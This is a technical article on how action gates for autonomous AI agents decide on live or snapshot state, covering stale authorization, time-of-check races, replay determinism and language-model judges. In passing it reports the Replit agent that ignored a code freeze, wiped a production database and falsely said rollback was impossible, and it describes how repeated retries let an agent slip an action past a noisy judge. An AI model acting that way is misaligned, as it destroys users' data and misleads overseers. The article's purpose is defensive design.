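# Snapshot and live-state evaluation of safety decisions for autonomous agents: freshness, reproducibility and auditability

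## The decision, the facts it reads and the time before the action

An autonomous agent is a software system that chooses its own actions as it works through a task. Today a large language model usually chooses the actions, and the agent uses tools to carry them out in other systems, such as issuing a refund, booking a seat, changing a database or starting a machine. Because the model can choose badly, many designs put an *action gate* between the agent and those systems to allow, refuse or defer a proposed action before it takes effect.

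A gate applies rules to facts that keep changing as budgets run down, people withdraw approvals and machines stop. It can apply the rules to a fixed copy of the facts, which makes the decision easy to repeat and check later. Or, when it decides, it can query the systems that hold the facts, which gives fresher values but makes the decision harder to reconstruct. Database engineers and access-control researchers have worked on parts of this problem for decades. Designs for AI agents are much newer, and many date from 2026 and are still prototypes or drafts.

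*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) calls the gate the Action Authorization Boundary and places it between the agent's reasoning and real execution. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft still in progress, splits the gate's job between two components. A decision point returns the verdict, and an enforcement point, located where the action happens, performs the action or holds it back. The verdict therefore has to travel from the decision point to the enforcement point before the action can happen.

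A gate has to be code that can block an action. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* illustrates this with an incident from July 2025. SaaStr, which was building an application on the coding platform Replit, had repeatedly told its agent that the code was frozen. The agent still ran a destructive migration against the live database and wiped records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The freeze existed only in the agent's instructions, and no code enforced it.

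### Restarting a conveyor

D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a factory example in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*. The conveyor at an assembly station is stopped while the station waits, and a task planner built on a language model proposes the command RESUME to restart it. The restart is allowed only if the line is in RUN mode and the gripper is open.

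The line's mode is separate from the belt's motion. The belt can be stopped while the line is in RUN mode, and that is when a restart makes sense. When an operator pauses the line, for instance to clear a jam, the mode changes to PAUSED and the belt must stay stopped.

The planner needs about a second to produce its proposal, and the proposal may then wait for a person to confirm it. Suppose the operator pauses the line during that wait. The RESUME command that arrives at the machine is still well formed, and nothing inside it has changed. It would start the conveyor on a line that somebody has just paused on purpose. (A real plant has safety-rated hardware for the worst of these cases. D'Agati and colleagues leave physical safety to that hardware and use their gate for ordinary commands upstream of it.)

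### Action, policy, state and time

The gate's decision on RESUME depends on four separate inputs. The *action* is the command with its target and parameters. The *policy* is the rule that a restart needs RUN mode and an open gripper. The *state* is the mode and gripper values that the gate reads. The *time* is the moment of evaluation, which also determines how old the request is. A change in any one of these can change the decision, even if the other three stay the same.

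State is different from permission in the ordinary sense of a login or an access token, though the two are easy to confuse. The planner's credentials remain valid after the operator's pause. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives similar cases from purchasing, where an agent may still hold a valid credential after another agent has spent the whole amount or an earlier attempt at the same purchase has gone through.

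Time is the easiest input for a design to leave out. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines authorization as a function of a tool call, an "agent passport" that states the agent's identity and limits, and a policy pack. The same three inputs must always give the same decision. Yet the rules also deny an action when the passport has expired, which depends on the clock. Unless the context inside the tool call includes the time, identical inputs can produce "allow" before the passport expires and "deny" afterwards. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists authoritative time as a separate input, alongside the active grant, the history of effects and a counter for the current policy. The policy counter is separate from the counter for application state, so an auditor can tell a change of rules from a change of facts.

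The source of the evaluation time also matters. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) has the system that maintains the relevant state certify the time, rather than relying on the caller's clock. Otherwise, a caller could evade a spending limit over a rolling 24 hours by supplying a later time, so that its recent spending fell outside the window.

### The owner's value and its copies

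In Peng's model, a policy is a pure function of the request and a list of values, P(request, values) → {allow, deny}. In the factory case, it receives "RUN" and "OPEN" and does not interact with the conveyor directly, so whether its decision is safe depends on where those values came from.

The station's programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that drives the machinery, owns the line's mode. *Live state* means the values such owners hold when queried. The planner and gate often read instead from a shared store that collects values from many machines. The store holds a *replica*, a copy that may lag behind the owner. When the operator presses pause, the controller's value changes at once, but the store's value changes only when the update arrives.

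A *snapshot* is an identified set of values that a decision reads and that stays fixed while the decision runs. Databases have long used snapshots. The manual for PostgreSQL, an open-source database, describes a snapshot as data "as it was some time ago", even if the underlying data have since changed. For the conveyor, a snapshot might hold `line.state = RUN` and `gripper.state = OPEN`, with an identifier and the time of reading.

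*Staleness* is the difference between the state a decision relied on and the current state. A snapshot's *age* is the time since the state was read. Age is only a rough guide to staleness. An hour-old snapshot still matches the line if nothing has changed, but a snapshot can be wrong one millisecond after the decision if the operator pauses the line in that time. A time limit alone therefore can't establish that a fact still holds, although it limits how long an error can persist.

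### From reading to effect

Between the planner's decision and the moving belt, D'Agati and colleagues distinguish several instants, in this order:

decision < validation ≤ last check < release ≤ effect

The *decision* is the moment when the planner selects RESUME, based on state it read earlier. *Validation* is the gate's first evaluation of the request, and the *last check* is its final reading of the state before it releases the command. *Release* hands the command to the middleware, the software that carries it to the machine. The *effect* is the conveyor starting. The sign between last check and release is a strict "less than" because the gate must read the state before releasing the command, so it never reads the state at the instant of release. The *unprotected interval* is the time between the last check and the effect, during which a change in the state goes undetected.

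A timeline with invented times shows how a restart can pass every check and still go wrong:

| Time (s) | Event | Mode at the controller | Mode in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Planner reads the store | RUN | RUN |
| 1.00 | Planner proposes RESUME | RUN | RUN |
| 1.05 | Gate reads the store and allows the restart | RUN | RUN |
| 1.06 | Operator pauses the line | PAUSED | RUN |
| 1.07 | Gate reads the store a last time | PAUSED | RUN |
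| 1.08 | Gate releases the command | PAUSED | RUN |
| 1.09 | News of the pause reaches the store | PAUSED | PAUSED |
| 1.10 | Controller starts the conveyor | PAUSED | PAUSED |

The gate read the store twice and got RUN both times. A pause at 0.50 seconds would have shown up in the first read. If the pause had come at 1.075 seconds, the gate would have missed it even with a store that had no lag, because it had already finished reading. D'Agati and colleagues define two failures of this kind. A *stale release* is a command that leaves the gate when its conditions no longer hold. A *stale effect* is an action that takes effect when its conditions are false in the controller's own state. By these definitions, the table shows a stale effect but no stale release, because the store still held RUN when the command left the gate.

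In office software, the gap between a decision and its action can last much longer than milliseconds, because actions sit in queues and wait for people. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading order that a system authorizes and puts in a queue. Before a worker process submits it, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. Nobody has edited the policy, and the worker still treats the order as approved. Peng calls this failure *stale authorization*, which means acting on an "allow" after the state that justified it has changed. The failure is serious because an action can have a permanent effect even though the evidence behind it, such as an approval or a saved copy of a web page, may hold only for a while. Santos-Grueiro (2026) refers to this mismatch in the title *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*.

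Conventional software has the same weakness. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the October 2025 outage to a check made too early. DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on, uses automated processes to keep its network addresses up to date by applying successive plans. One process checked only at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second process applied a much newer plan. By AWS's account, the first process's check "was stale by this time", so it did not stop that process from overwriting the newer plan with its old one. The second process's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan as outdated, which removed every address for the service's regional endpoint. Customers had trouble reaching the service for almost three hours.

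### When the gate has no usable facts

If the store is unreachable, the gate has no value to read. A gate *fails closed* if it refuses an action when required information is missing, too old or unverifiable. The prototype of D'Agati and colleagues does this when it can't reach its store, when a rule refers to a value that doesn't exist, and when a value has a type that the rule can't compare. Fatmi also allows the gate to defer the action. Failing closed is a good default for RESUME, since wrongly refusing a restart causes some delay.

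Refusing by default is a bad rule for stop commands. If the planner asks to halt the station and the gate refuses because the store is offline, the belt keeps running. D'Agati and colleagues therefore have the gate check only the format of ordinary stop commands, regardless of the request's state or age. The operator's policy determines which commands count as stops, so a planner can't avoid the other checks by labelling a restart as a stop. Emergency stops take a separate path that never passes through the gate.

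Failing closed also makes the records ambiguous if the gate logs every refusal in the same way. The gate may refuse because the line is PAUSED, which means the policy worked, or because it lost its own policy store, which means something is broken. Saha's draft advises against reporting such an internal failure as a routine denial, because nobody could then distinguish the two.

### Three questions about one decision

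When a restart goes wrong, people tend to mix up three questions by asking only whether the gate made the right decision. The three are whether the decision was correct given the facts the gate read, whether those facts were still true when the restart took effect, and whether someone else can verify both later.

In the timeline above, the decision was correct for the facts it read, because RUN and OPEN satisfy the rule, but those facts were false by the time the belt moved. A wrong decision can also turn out to be harmless. For example, a gate with a bug that ignores the gripper could allow a restart while the gripper is closed, and the gripper could happen to open before the belt moves. An engineer who looks only at outcomes would miss this bug. Fresher facts wouldn't fix it, just as better rules wouldn't have fixed the stale facts in the timeline.

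A condition can hold when a request is planned and again when it takes effect, but fail in between. Suppose the operator pauses the line, clears the jam and resumes while the request is in transit. The line is in RUN mode at the effect, as the planner assumed, but it has stopped in the meantime, and a plant may well want a new request before anything restarts. D'Agati and colleagues treat this as a choice for each deployment, where the rule can require either that a condition holds at the effect or that it has held without a break.

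The state will have changed by the time an auditor checks a decision, so the auditor needs a record of the values that the gate read, the policy in force and the evaluation time. The gate must also give the same answer when it is run again on the same inputs. Otherwise, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues, audit logs become unverifiable. Saha's draft requires enough evidence to re-derive every verdict, which addresses whether the decision was correct.

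Evidence about an action's effect has to be collected after the action. The same draft requires the enforcement point to report the outcome of every action it had permission to perform. A report that the conveyor started doesn't show what mode the line was in at that moment unless the controller recorded the mode too. D'Agati and colleagues keep authorization, release and effect as separate entries, and the effect stays "unknown" unless the machine reports it. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for that report. After the SaaStr deletion, the agent claimed that a rollback was impossible, but a restore then worked. According to the UT Austin lecture, the agent's account was the only record.

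### A live value is a small snapshot

Querying the controller directly, without a store, still gives the gate a snapshot, but one with a single entry. If the controller returns RUN, that value has to cross the network, so it is already some milliseconds old when the gate compares it with the rule, and it does not change when the controller's state does. If the gate then queries the gripper, it holds two such snapshots, taken at different moments.

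Reading live state removes the replica's lag, so the gate uses a more recent value. But that value is fixed once the gate reads it, and the state can still change before the action. The exception is a check inside the system that owns the state. The controller can read its own mode and start the belt within one cycle of its program, which leaves no room for a pause in between. This works only for state the controller owns. If the restart also depended on a production order in the factory's scheduling system, the controller would have only a copy of that order.

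In practice, snapshot and live-state evaluation therefore differ less than their names suggest, because every gate fixes some values at some moment. Designers can choose which values to fix, when to fix them, and what to check again before the action takes effect. For the conveyor, a gate could fix both values when it validates the request, and the controller could check the line's mode once more just before the belt moves. A gate that reads live state can also store each value as it reads it, which gives an auditor the same material as a snapshot would.

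## Evaluating a decision over a fixed snapshot

A gate that collects all its values before it starts to decide can treat the decision as a mathematical function. Fatmi writes it as

Eval(A, P, S) → {PERMIT, DEFER, DENY}

where A is the proposed action in a standard format, P is the set of policies in force and S is the state. For the conveyor, A is RESUME with its target, P is one particular version of the restart rule, and S holds `line.state = RUN` and `gripper.state = OPEN`. DEFER suspends the action until something in P or S changes. If a rule depends on the time, the moment of evaluation is one of the values in S.

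The function is *deterministic* if equal inputs always give equal outputs. For any two runs k and k′ with the same A, P and S,

Evalₖ(A, P, S) = Evalₖ′(A, P, S)

The restart rule is deterministic even though it gives PERMIT in RUN mode and DENY after a pause, because the two states differ. In Fatmi's design, human approval also changes the state. It becomes part of S, and the gate evaluates the action again rather than releasing it directly.

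A program can easily break this condition by depending on values that aren't passed to it as arguments.

### A hidden clock in the restart rule

Suppose the plant decides that a restart request expires after five seconds. A programmer might write the rule like this:

```
allow_restart(request):
    mode    = store.get("line.state")
    gripper = store.get("gripper.state")
    age     = clock.now() - request.created_at
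    return mode == "RUN" and gripper == "OPEN" and age <= 5 s
```

The function has four inputs: the request, the results of two network calls, and the system clock. Suppose the request dates from 10:00:00 and the gate evaluates it at 10:00:03, with the line in RUN mode and the gripper open. The gate allows the restart. When an engineer runs the same function on the same request the next morning, the function refuses it because the request is almost a day old, even if the line is running and the gripper is open. The engineer can't tell from that refusal whether the gate made a mistake the day before.

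In the repaired version, separate code reads the store and the clock first and puts the results into `state`:

```
allow_restart(action, policy, state):
    if state lacks any required value: return DENY
    age = state.evaluated_at - action.created_at
    if state.line_mode == "RUN" and state.gripper == "OPEN"
       and age <= policy.max_age: return PERMIT
    return DENY
```

The rerun now gets the same three-second age as the gate did and returns PERMIT. The five-second limit has moved into the policy, so if somebody shortens it to two seconds overnight, the engineer can still run the old version of the policy. Fatmi recommends this kind of separation for the whole evaluator, which should make no network requests, do no remote lookups and change no state during evaluation.

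If anything, the repair makes the facts slightly older when the gate applies the rule, because the reads now happen before the evaluation starts instead of during it.

### Formats, rule order and missing values

Agents describe the same action in different ways. In one of Fatmi's examples, one request to deploy a payments service uses `env: prod` and another uses `environment: production`. The gate converts both to one *canonical* form by putting the fields in a set order, filling in defaults and replacing synonyms. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, which is the same for both requests.

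Fatmi's claim that authorization over the raw proposals "cannot be deterministic" is too strong, because a program that compares raw text can always give the same answer to the same text. It may still give different answers to two texts that describe the same action.

Normalizing requests also requires judgement about which differences matter. In an email example, Fatmi's gate drops a trailing space from the message body, which is harmless there but would not be in a password. Free prose is harder to normalize. Fatmi's deployment example includes the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production", and a gate that used a language model to interpret such sentences could produce different canonical actions for the same sentence on different runs. The variations that Fatmi specifies for the test workload are easier to normalize: reordered parameters, aliases, other file formats, other field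 layouts and omitted defaults.

Rule order matters whenever two rules apply to the same action. Suppose one rule permits restarts in RUN mode, another denies restarts during a shift change, and the gate uses the first matching rule it finds. Two gates with identical rules can disagree if they load those rules in whatever order the disk returns them. The designer has to specify an order, or a principle such as "any denial wins". Copies of a gate must also use the same policy version, which is why Fatmi requires strong consistency for policy within each customer's domain.

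The policy needs to state its time zone, because even a recorded time can be ambiguous without one. If the plant forbids restarts after 22:00, a request at 21:30 UTC passes on a server that uses UTC and fails on one set to Italian summer time, where it is 23:30.

Missing values need an entry in the snapshot too. Suppose the store times out when the gate reads the gripper's state, and the gate fails closed. If the snapshot holds only the line's mode, an auditor may later take the gripper's state from another log and get PERMIT where the gate returned DENY. An explicit entry such as `gripper.state = UNAVAILABLE` makes the refusal repeatable. When a value is missing, the default decision also has to be the safe one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a grading script that counted a failed call to its judging model as a verdict of "safe". The script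 did not save the number of failed calls, so nobody can correct the scores.

### Making a whole run repeatable

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies these ideas to a gate modelled on insurance. Before an agent deletes a table or pays a refund, the gate estimates the reserve needed to cover the possible loss and checks whether it fits within a budget. If it doesn't, the gate substitutes a safer action, such as recording the proposed deletion without carrying it out, or passes the request to a person.

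Chen requires *bitwise replay determinism*, meaning that two runs with the same sequence of proposals, starting state and contract (the gate's budget, policy version and other settings) must produce byte-for-byte identical decisions, budget balances, audit events and resulting states. Two runs that both return PERMIT but write different audit events would satisfy Fatmi's equation but not Chen's requirement.

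Chen's gate may not read the system clock. It numbers its evaluations consecutively, and any rule that depends on clock time receives the time as an explicit input, with the time zone and precision set by the contract. The gate also estimates losses by random simulation, so it needs repeatable random numbers. It derives the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, from a hash of the action's identifier, the state's hash, the estimator's version and the contract's identifier. The same action in the same state therefore gets the same simulated outcomes. Upgrading the estimator changes the seed, which makes the upgrade visible in the results. When a proposal is ambiguous, the gate sorts the possible readings in a fixed order without querying the language model for clarification.

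The state needs a standard form before hashing because a database can return the same rows in a different order each time. Chen's gate sorts tables and columns by name and rows by primary key, converts timestamps to UTC at millisecond precision, rounds decimal numbers to six places, and then applies the hash function SHA-256. Two snapshots that list the gripper and the line's mode in different orders therefore get the same hash. Rounding reduces small numerical differences between types of computer but can't remove them all, because two machines may still compute values on either side of a rounding boundary.

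The running code may not meet this requirement as fully as the specification suggests. Chen has unit tests for individual parts, including the state hashing. A test that runs the whole gate repeatedly and compares the complete audit stream bit by bit was still planned for a later version.

### Ten thousand repetitions on one workstation

Fatmi ran a repetition test on Faramesh, the prototype of the gate described above, and it produced the same hash in all 10,000 repetitions. The gate ran as one Python process with a local log on an eight-core Apple M1 workstation with 32 GB of memory. The default set-up had 256 policies and 64 KB of state.

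Fatmi's commentary connects that hash to the canonical form of the request, so the result is evidence about normalization at least as much as about verdicts. In another experiment, which dealt with the verdicts, Fatmi generated random agent outputs that all mapped to the same canonical action, held the policy and state constant, and got the same decision every time.

The same prototype gave these timings:

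| Step | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the action to canonical form | 0.42 ms | 1.70 ms |
| Applying the policies | 0.94 ms | 4.35 ms |
| Recording the decision | 0.71 ms | 3.18 ms |
| Whole decision | 2.24 ms | 9.61 ms |

Half of the decisions took no more than 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. That is very little compared with the time a planner takes to propose a restart, which is about a second. But the total covers only the three steps in the table and excludes the time to fetch facts from other systems. Fetching could easily be the slowest part for a gate that has to query a factory store and a budget service before each decision.

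The developer tested their own prototype with synthetic requests, on one machine and one version of Python. Differences in number handling or sorting tend to show up when the same code moves to another processor or software version, so 10,000 repetitions on the same setup can't reveal them.

Determinism also does not show that the policy is correct or that the facts are current. A gate that does not check the gripper would return the same wrong PERMIT 10,000 times, and so would one that kept evaluating the same outdated snapshot. Fatmi excludes policy correctness from the evaluation and accepts that state can change between check and use unless the system locks everything globally.

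### Would a log of live reads do as well?

If a snapshot guarantees neither correctness nor freshness, it needs some other justification. The usual ones are incident analysis, equal treatment, policy testing and independent verification. A log of live reads serves some of these purposes just as well.

Take incident analysis. A complete log of live reads, kept with the request and the rule, lets an engineer repeat the decision exactly. The log falls short when the engineer asks about something the gate never read. Many programs stop at the first failed condition, so if the line was PAUSED, the gate may not have asked about the gripper at all. The engineer then can't find out whether the gate would have refused anyway. A snapshot taken before the evaluation holds both values. (It shows both at the same moment only if the system collected them consistently, which takes extra work.)

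A snapshot has a clearer advantage when several cases should be decided on the same facts. Suppose two customers request identical refunds a minute apart, and the refund limit depends on an exchange rate. If the agent reads the rate live, it may change between the requests, so that one customer gets the refund and the other doesn't. Reviewers could find the reason in the log afterwards, but using one snapshot for all of the day's requests would prevent the difference.

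Whether a company should use a shared snapshot depends on the fact in question. Using a common daily exchange rate is a reasonable convention. But if an operator orders a pause between two restart requests, a company that evaluates both against the same snapshot would wrongly treat them as equal.

Policy testing means running old actions through new rules. Fatmi did this with a stricter policy set, which denied some previously permitted actions, but describes how many only as "non-trivial". Chen collected 360 sequences of proposals from three language models in four database scenarios and ran each sequence through the gate at several budgets. No sequence led to a destructive action, such as deleting a table, at any tested budget up to 6,250 units, but 53.3% did at 6,500 units. Because the proposals stayed the same, Chen could attribute the jump to the budget rather than to chance differences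 in what the models proposed.

A log of live reads is enough to test a new rule on past decisions if the new rule uses the same facts as the old one. But suppose the plant's operators want to know how often a new rule requiring a closed safety guard would have stopped a restart. The old gate never read the guard's state, so they would need a snapshot that included it. The test depends on how many facts the gate stored, and a gate that reads live state could store extra ones too.

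Both methods also fail to capture how an agent reacts to refusals. Replaying old proposals shows how a new policy would have treated them, but the agent might have proposed something else after the new policy refused one. In Chen's live low-budget trials, the models made on average between 1.0 and 2.4 further costly proposals after the first refusal, depending on the model and task.

For independent verification after the event, a log again works about as well as a snapshot. The verifier needs the actual values in either case, since a hash can confirm that a stored state is the right one but can't be used to reconstruct it. A snapshot is more useful for checks made before the event. Suppose two independently written gates must agree before any restart at the plant. If each reads live state, they could disagree because one program has a bug or because the operator pressed pause between the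 two reads. Giving both gates the same snapshot rules out the second cause, so any disagreement must come from the programs.

Requiring a snapshot is most justified when several decisions or evaluators must use the same facts. A careful log of live reads is usually enough to explain a single decision.

### When a language model is the judge

Some rules are hard to write as code. For example, a company that wants to block emails that make unauthorized promises might use a language model to judge each draft. Even with a fixed snapshot, the model may return different verdicts on different runs.

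One cause is deliberate randomness. Models normally choose each *token*, a word or part of a word, partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the highest-scoring token. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced how often repeated verdicts flipped, from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of 29 questions.

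Rounding is a likely cause of the remaining variation. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Cloud services process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order of addition. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this may change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* found results that fit this explanation. In two runs of the same models at the equivalent of temperature zero, at most one response in 100 per file was identical, and responses that differed typically shared their first few hundred characters.

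Fixing the model version doesn't guarantee the same verdict on every run. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four model judges ten times each on pairs of chatbot answers, at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform, where the reported model version stayed constant. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause but offers rounding, hardware differences and the influence of other customers' requests as hypotheses.

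*AURA-Eval* (2026) comes closer than chatbot rankings to the task of approving an agent's actions. It had three models judge whether agents had acted safely in recorded scenarios, and each judge saw the same 84 cases three times. Each judge's three verdicts agreed in 94.0% to 98.8% of cases, so between one and five cases per judge got mixed verdicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a larger sample to judge whether agents had misreported incomplete work. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 inputs eight times each, with each input byte-identical across repeats, and gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time.

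At the other extreme, *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of outcomes for individual prompts changed between otherwise identical runs. That study deliberately used two chatbots that were nearly tied in a published comparison, and it cautions that judges that classify responses as safe or unsafe need to be measured separately. None of these studies tested a judge that was blocking live actions. Still, a low average flip rate can hide a lot of variation in borderline cases. For example, Ayyagari's main judge had a flip rate of around 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once.

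Agents make this worse because they can retry. If a judge wrongly allows an action in 5% of independent runs, an agent that submits the action ten times has about a 40% chance of getting it through (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The gate can prevent this by storing the first verdict and reusing it for identical inputs. But if the judge's input includes the evaluation time, no two inputs are identical, so the gate should compare only the facts that the judge needs.

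Recording the judge's verdict also restores part of the audit, because an auditor can then confirm that the gate acted correctly on that verdict. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats the judge's call as a step in the agent's recorded history, and a deterministic policy then uses that history. In the notation above, "the judge returned *safe*" becomes a value in S.

The auditor still can't re-derive the verdict from the original facts, and recording the verdict doesn't make it correct. Running the judge many more times would at least show whether the recorded answer was typical. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) requires, among other things, the exact model version, the full input, and either the sampling settings or a stated bound on the variation to replay a model's decisions. Even then, the provider may have withdrawn the model, as happened with an older version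 of Gemini during Ayyagari's study.

Policy testing is affected most, because a recorded verdict applies only to the policy text the judge read. If the company rewrites the policy, it needs new verdicts, and some of the changes from the old ones will be noise. A judge may also react to wording alone. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes as a minimum requirement that a judge's verdict stay the same when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning.

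Designers can limit the damage by giving the judge less authority. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which deals with self-improving agents, deterministic checks surround the model, and their rejections override its approval, "never the reverse". For the conveyor, the fixed rule would refuse a restart in PAUSED mode whatever a model concluded from the operator's notes, so variation in the judge's verdicts could affect only restarts that the rule allowed.

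## Evaluating a decision over live state

A gate that evaluates over live state fetches values only after RESUME arrives. It works out which facts the restart rule needs and queries the system that holds each one, here the station's controller for the line's mode and the gripper's controller for the gripper's position. It then applies the rule to the returned values and releases or refuses the command.

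Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program for evaluating authorization rules, supports this method and others. OPA's *External Data* lists five ways to supply facts. In four of them, the facts are in place before evaluation starts, for instance in a login token or in a replica that OPA holds in memory. In the fifth, the rule sends a web request to an external server during evaluation.

The main reason to query owners directly is to see a recent pause or revocation. In the conveyor timeline, the controller would have returned PAUSED while the lagging store still returned RUN. The store was only 30 milliseconds behind, but replicas can lag by much more. In one of Open Policy Agent's examples, a central server copies the source every five minutes and OPA downloads the result every two, so a withdrawn approval could keep working for up to seven minutes.

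*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) argues for live evaluation with a theorem that if the relevant state keeps changing, a system that doesn't recompute permission at execution time will eventually act on invalid permission. This holds only if the changes affect the rule's result. For example, a motor's temperature can vary all day without crossing its limit. Recomputing permission also doesn't close the unprotected interval between the check and the action.

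### What live reads cost

Each query delays the decision. If the two controllers each take 20 milliseconds to respond, the gate waits 40 milliseconds when it queries them in turn, or about 20 when it queries them in parallel. Fatmi's prototype took about 2 milliseconds to make a whole decision without such queries.

The gate also needs every source to be available. If a rule depends on five systems that fail independently and are each up 99.9% of the time, all five are up together about 99.5% of the time. The gate then can't evaluate the rule for about seven minutes a day, compared with a minute and a half for one system. AWS's *Retrieving external data for a PDP in OPA* recommends keeping the external data in a fast database such as DynamoDB where possible. That reduces the delay, but if the data is maintained in another system, the gate is querying a replica. DynamoDB can fail too, as it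 did in October 2025.

A live read can also return stale data. Open Policy Agent (OPA) describes data pulled during evaluation as "perfectly fresh", but according to its *HTTP* reference, the function that fetches this data can reuse an earlier answer when a request is repeated, instead of making a new outbound call. The remote service largely controls how long OPA may reuse its answer, so the service that reports the line's mode has to forbid caching if the gate is to detect a pause immediately.

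The last cost is the one from the hidden-clock example: nobody can rerun the decision unless the gate kept what it read.

### Checking again while the action runs

RESUME starts a continuing action. If somebody closes the gripper five seconds after the belt starts, a gate that checked only before the start won't detect it.

*Usage control* extends the check over the whole period of use. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) traces the idea to Sandhu and Park, who in 2003 added "continuity" and "mutability" to access control. Continuity means the system keeps deciding during use, and mutability means the facts can change during that time, sometimes because of the use itself. A later version of the model, UCON+, monitors the facts and re-evaluates the rules when a fact changes.

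*Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022) distinguishes conditions in a usage-control policy that must hold before use from those that must hold throughout use. For the conveyor, a supervisor's confirmation might be needed only for the start, while RUN mode and an open gripper would be required for as long as the belt moves.

If a condition stops holding while an action is under way, the system has to handle the unfinished action. Stopping a conveyor belt is easy, but stopping a database migration halfway may leave the data in a worse state than finishing it or never starting. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three times when a workflow can check permission: at the start, at each access to data, or just before it returns its results. A check at each access catches a revocation partway through, but the workflow may then fail and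 have to undo some of its work. A check at the end can keep a report from someone who has lost the right to read it, but it comes too late to stop a refund that the agent has already paid.

The response can limit the agent's authority without stopping it completely. Shajari applies usage control to a trading agent whose developers tested it only under certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. If those assumptions stop holding, the system can lower the agent's position limits, require human approval or let it only recommend trades, even though the agent itself has not changed. New evidence can later restore its authority, up to a ceiling that the agent's principal has set.

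### A combination that never existed

Live reads of two systems happen at two different moments. Suppose the line is in RUN mode with the gripper closed around a part, so the restart rule should refuse RESUME. The station also opens the gripper automatically after a pause, so that the operator can remove the part. The times here are invented:

| Time (ms) | Event | Actual mode | Actual gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
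| 0 | Gate queries the mode and gets RUN | RUN | CLOSED |
| 10 | Operator pauses the line | PAUSED | CLOSED |
| 20 | Station opens the gripper | PAUSED | OPEN |
| 30 | Gate queries the gripper and gets OPEN | PAUSED | OPEN |
| 31 | Gate allows the restart | PAUSED | OPEN |

The gate approved the restart based on RUN and OPEN, a combination that never existed. Each controller returned the correct value when it was read, and neither value came from a lagging store. Given the actual values of both facts at any of the five moments in the table, the rule would have refused the restart.

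Querying the gripper first would have prevented this mistake, because the gate would have read CLOSED. But that order can also produce a mixed read. If the line starts PAUSED with the gripper open, the gate can read OPEN, and then the gripper can close and the line can return to RUN before the gate reads RUN. Sending both queries at once makes a mixed read less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Researchers noticed this problem long before AI agents. *Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems (Extended Version)* (Lee and Winslett, 2006) studies systems that collect certified attributes from many parties over an extended period and use them together to prove that someone has permission. A related article, *Enforcing Safety and Consistency Constraints in Policy-Based Authorization Systems*, compares such a collection to a partial snapshot and notes that these systems did not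 define a consistent global state in which to check the policy.

Querying the mode again after the gripper doesn't catch a mixed read within a single Open Policy Agent (OPA) evaluation. OPA's *HTTP* reference states that identical requests within one evaluation always return the same value, so the second query would return RUN again. This keeps a rule from using two different values for one fact, but it also hides the pause. A database that holds both the mode and the gripper state can prevent the mixed read by returning them from one snapshot.

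### Races between a check and its use

Even a consistent pair of values can change before the command takes effect. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) race. In the classic case, a program checks whether a user may open the file with a certain name, then opens whatever file has that name. If the name is switched to a different file in between, the program applies one file's permission to another. Peng's budget example is also a TOCTOU race, since each spending check is correct for the balance it read, but together the two checks allow too much spending.

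Agents make the gap much longer because they read something, pass it to a language model and act only after the model answers. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) notes that the time between looking at a screen and clicking can't be shorter than the model's response time. For the browser agents discussed below, that is typically 5 to 15 seconds.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for these races. They started from AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. They removed tasks that tested prompt injection and those that needed fewer than two tool calls, since a race needs both a check and a later use. Of the remaining 66 tasks, they labelled 56 by hand as potentially vulnerable, meaning one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed.

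They then tried three defences on an agent that used GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage "check first, then act" plans reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The third defence merged risky pairs into one tool, so the agent no longer had to run the model between the two calls. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

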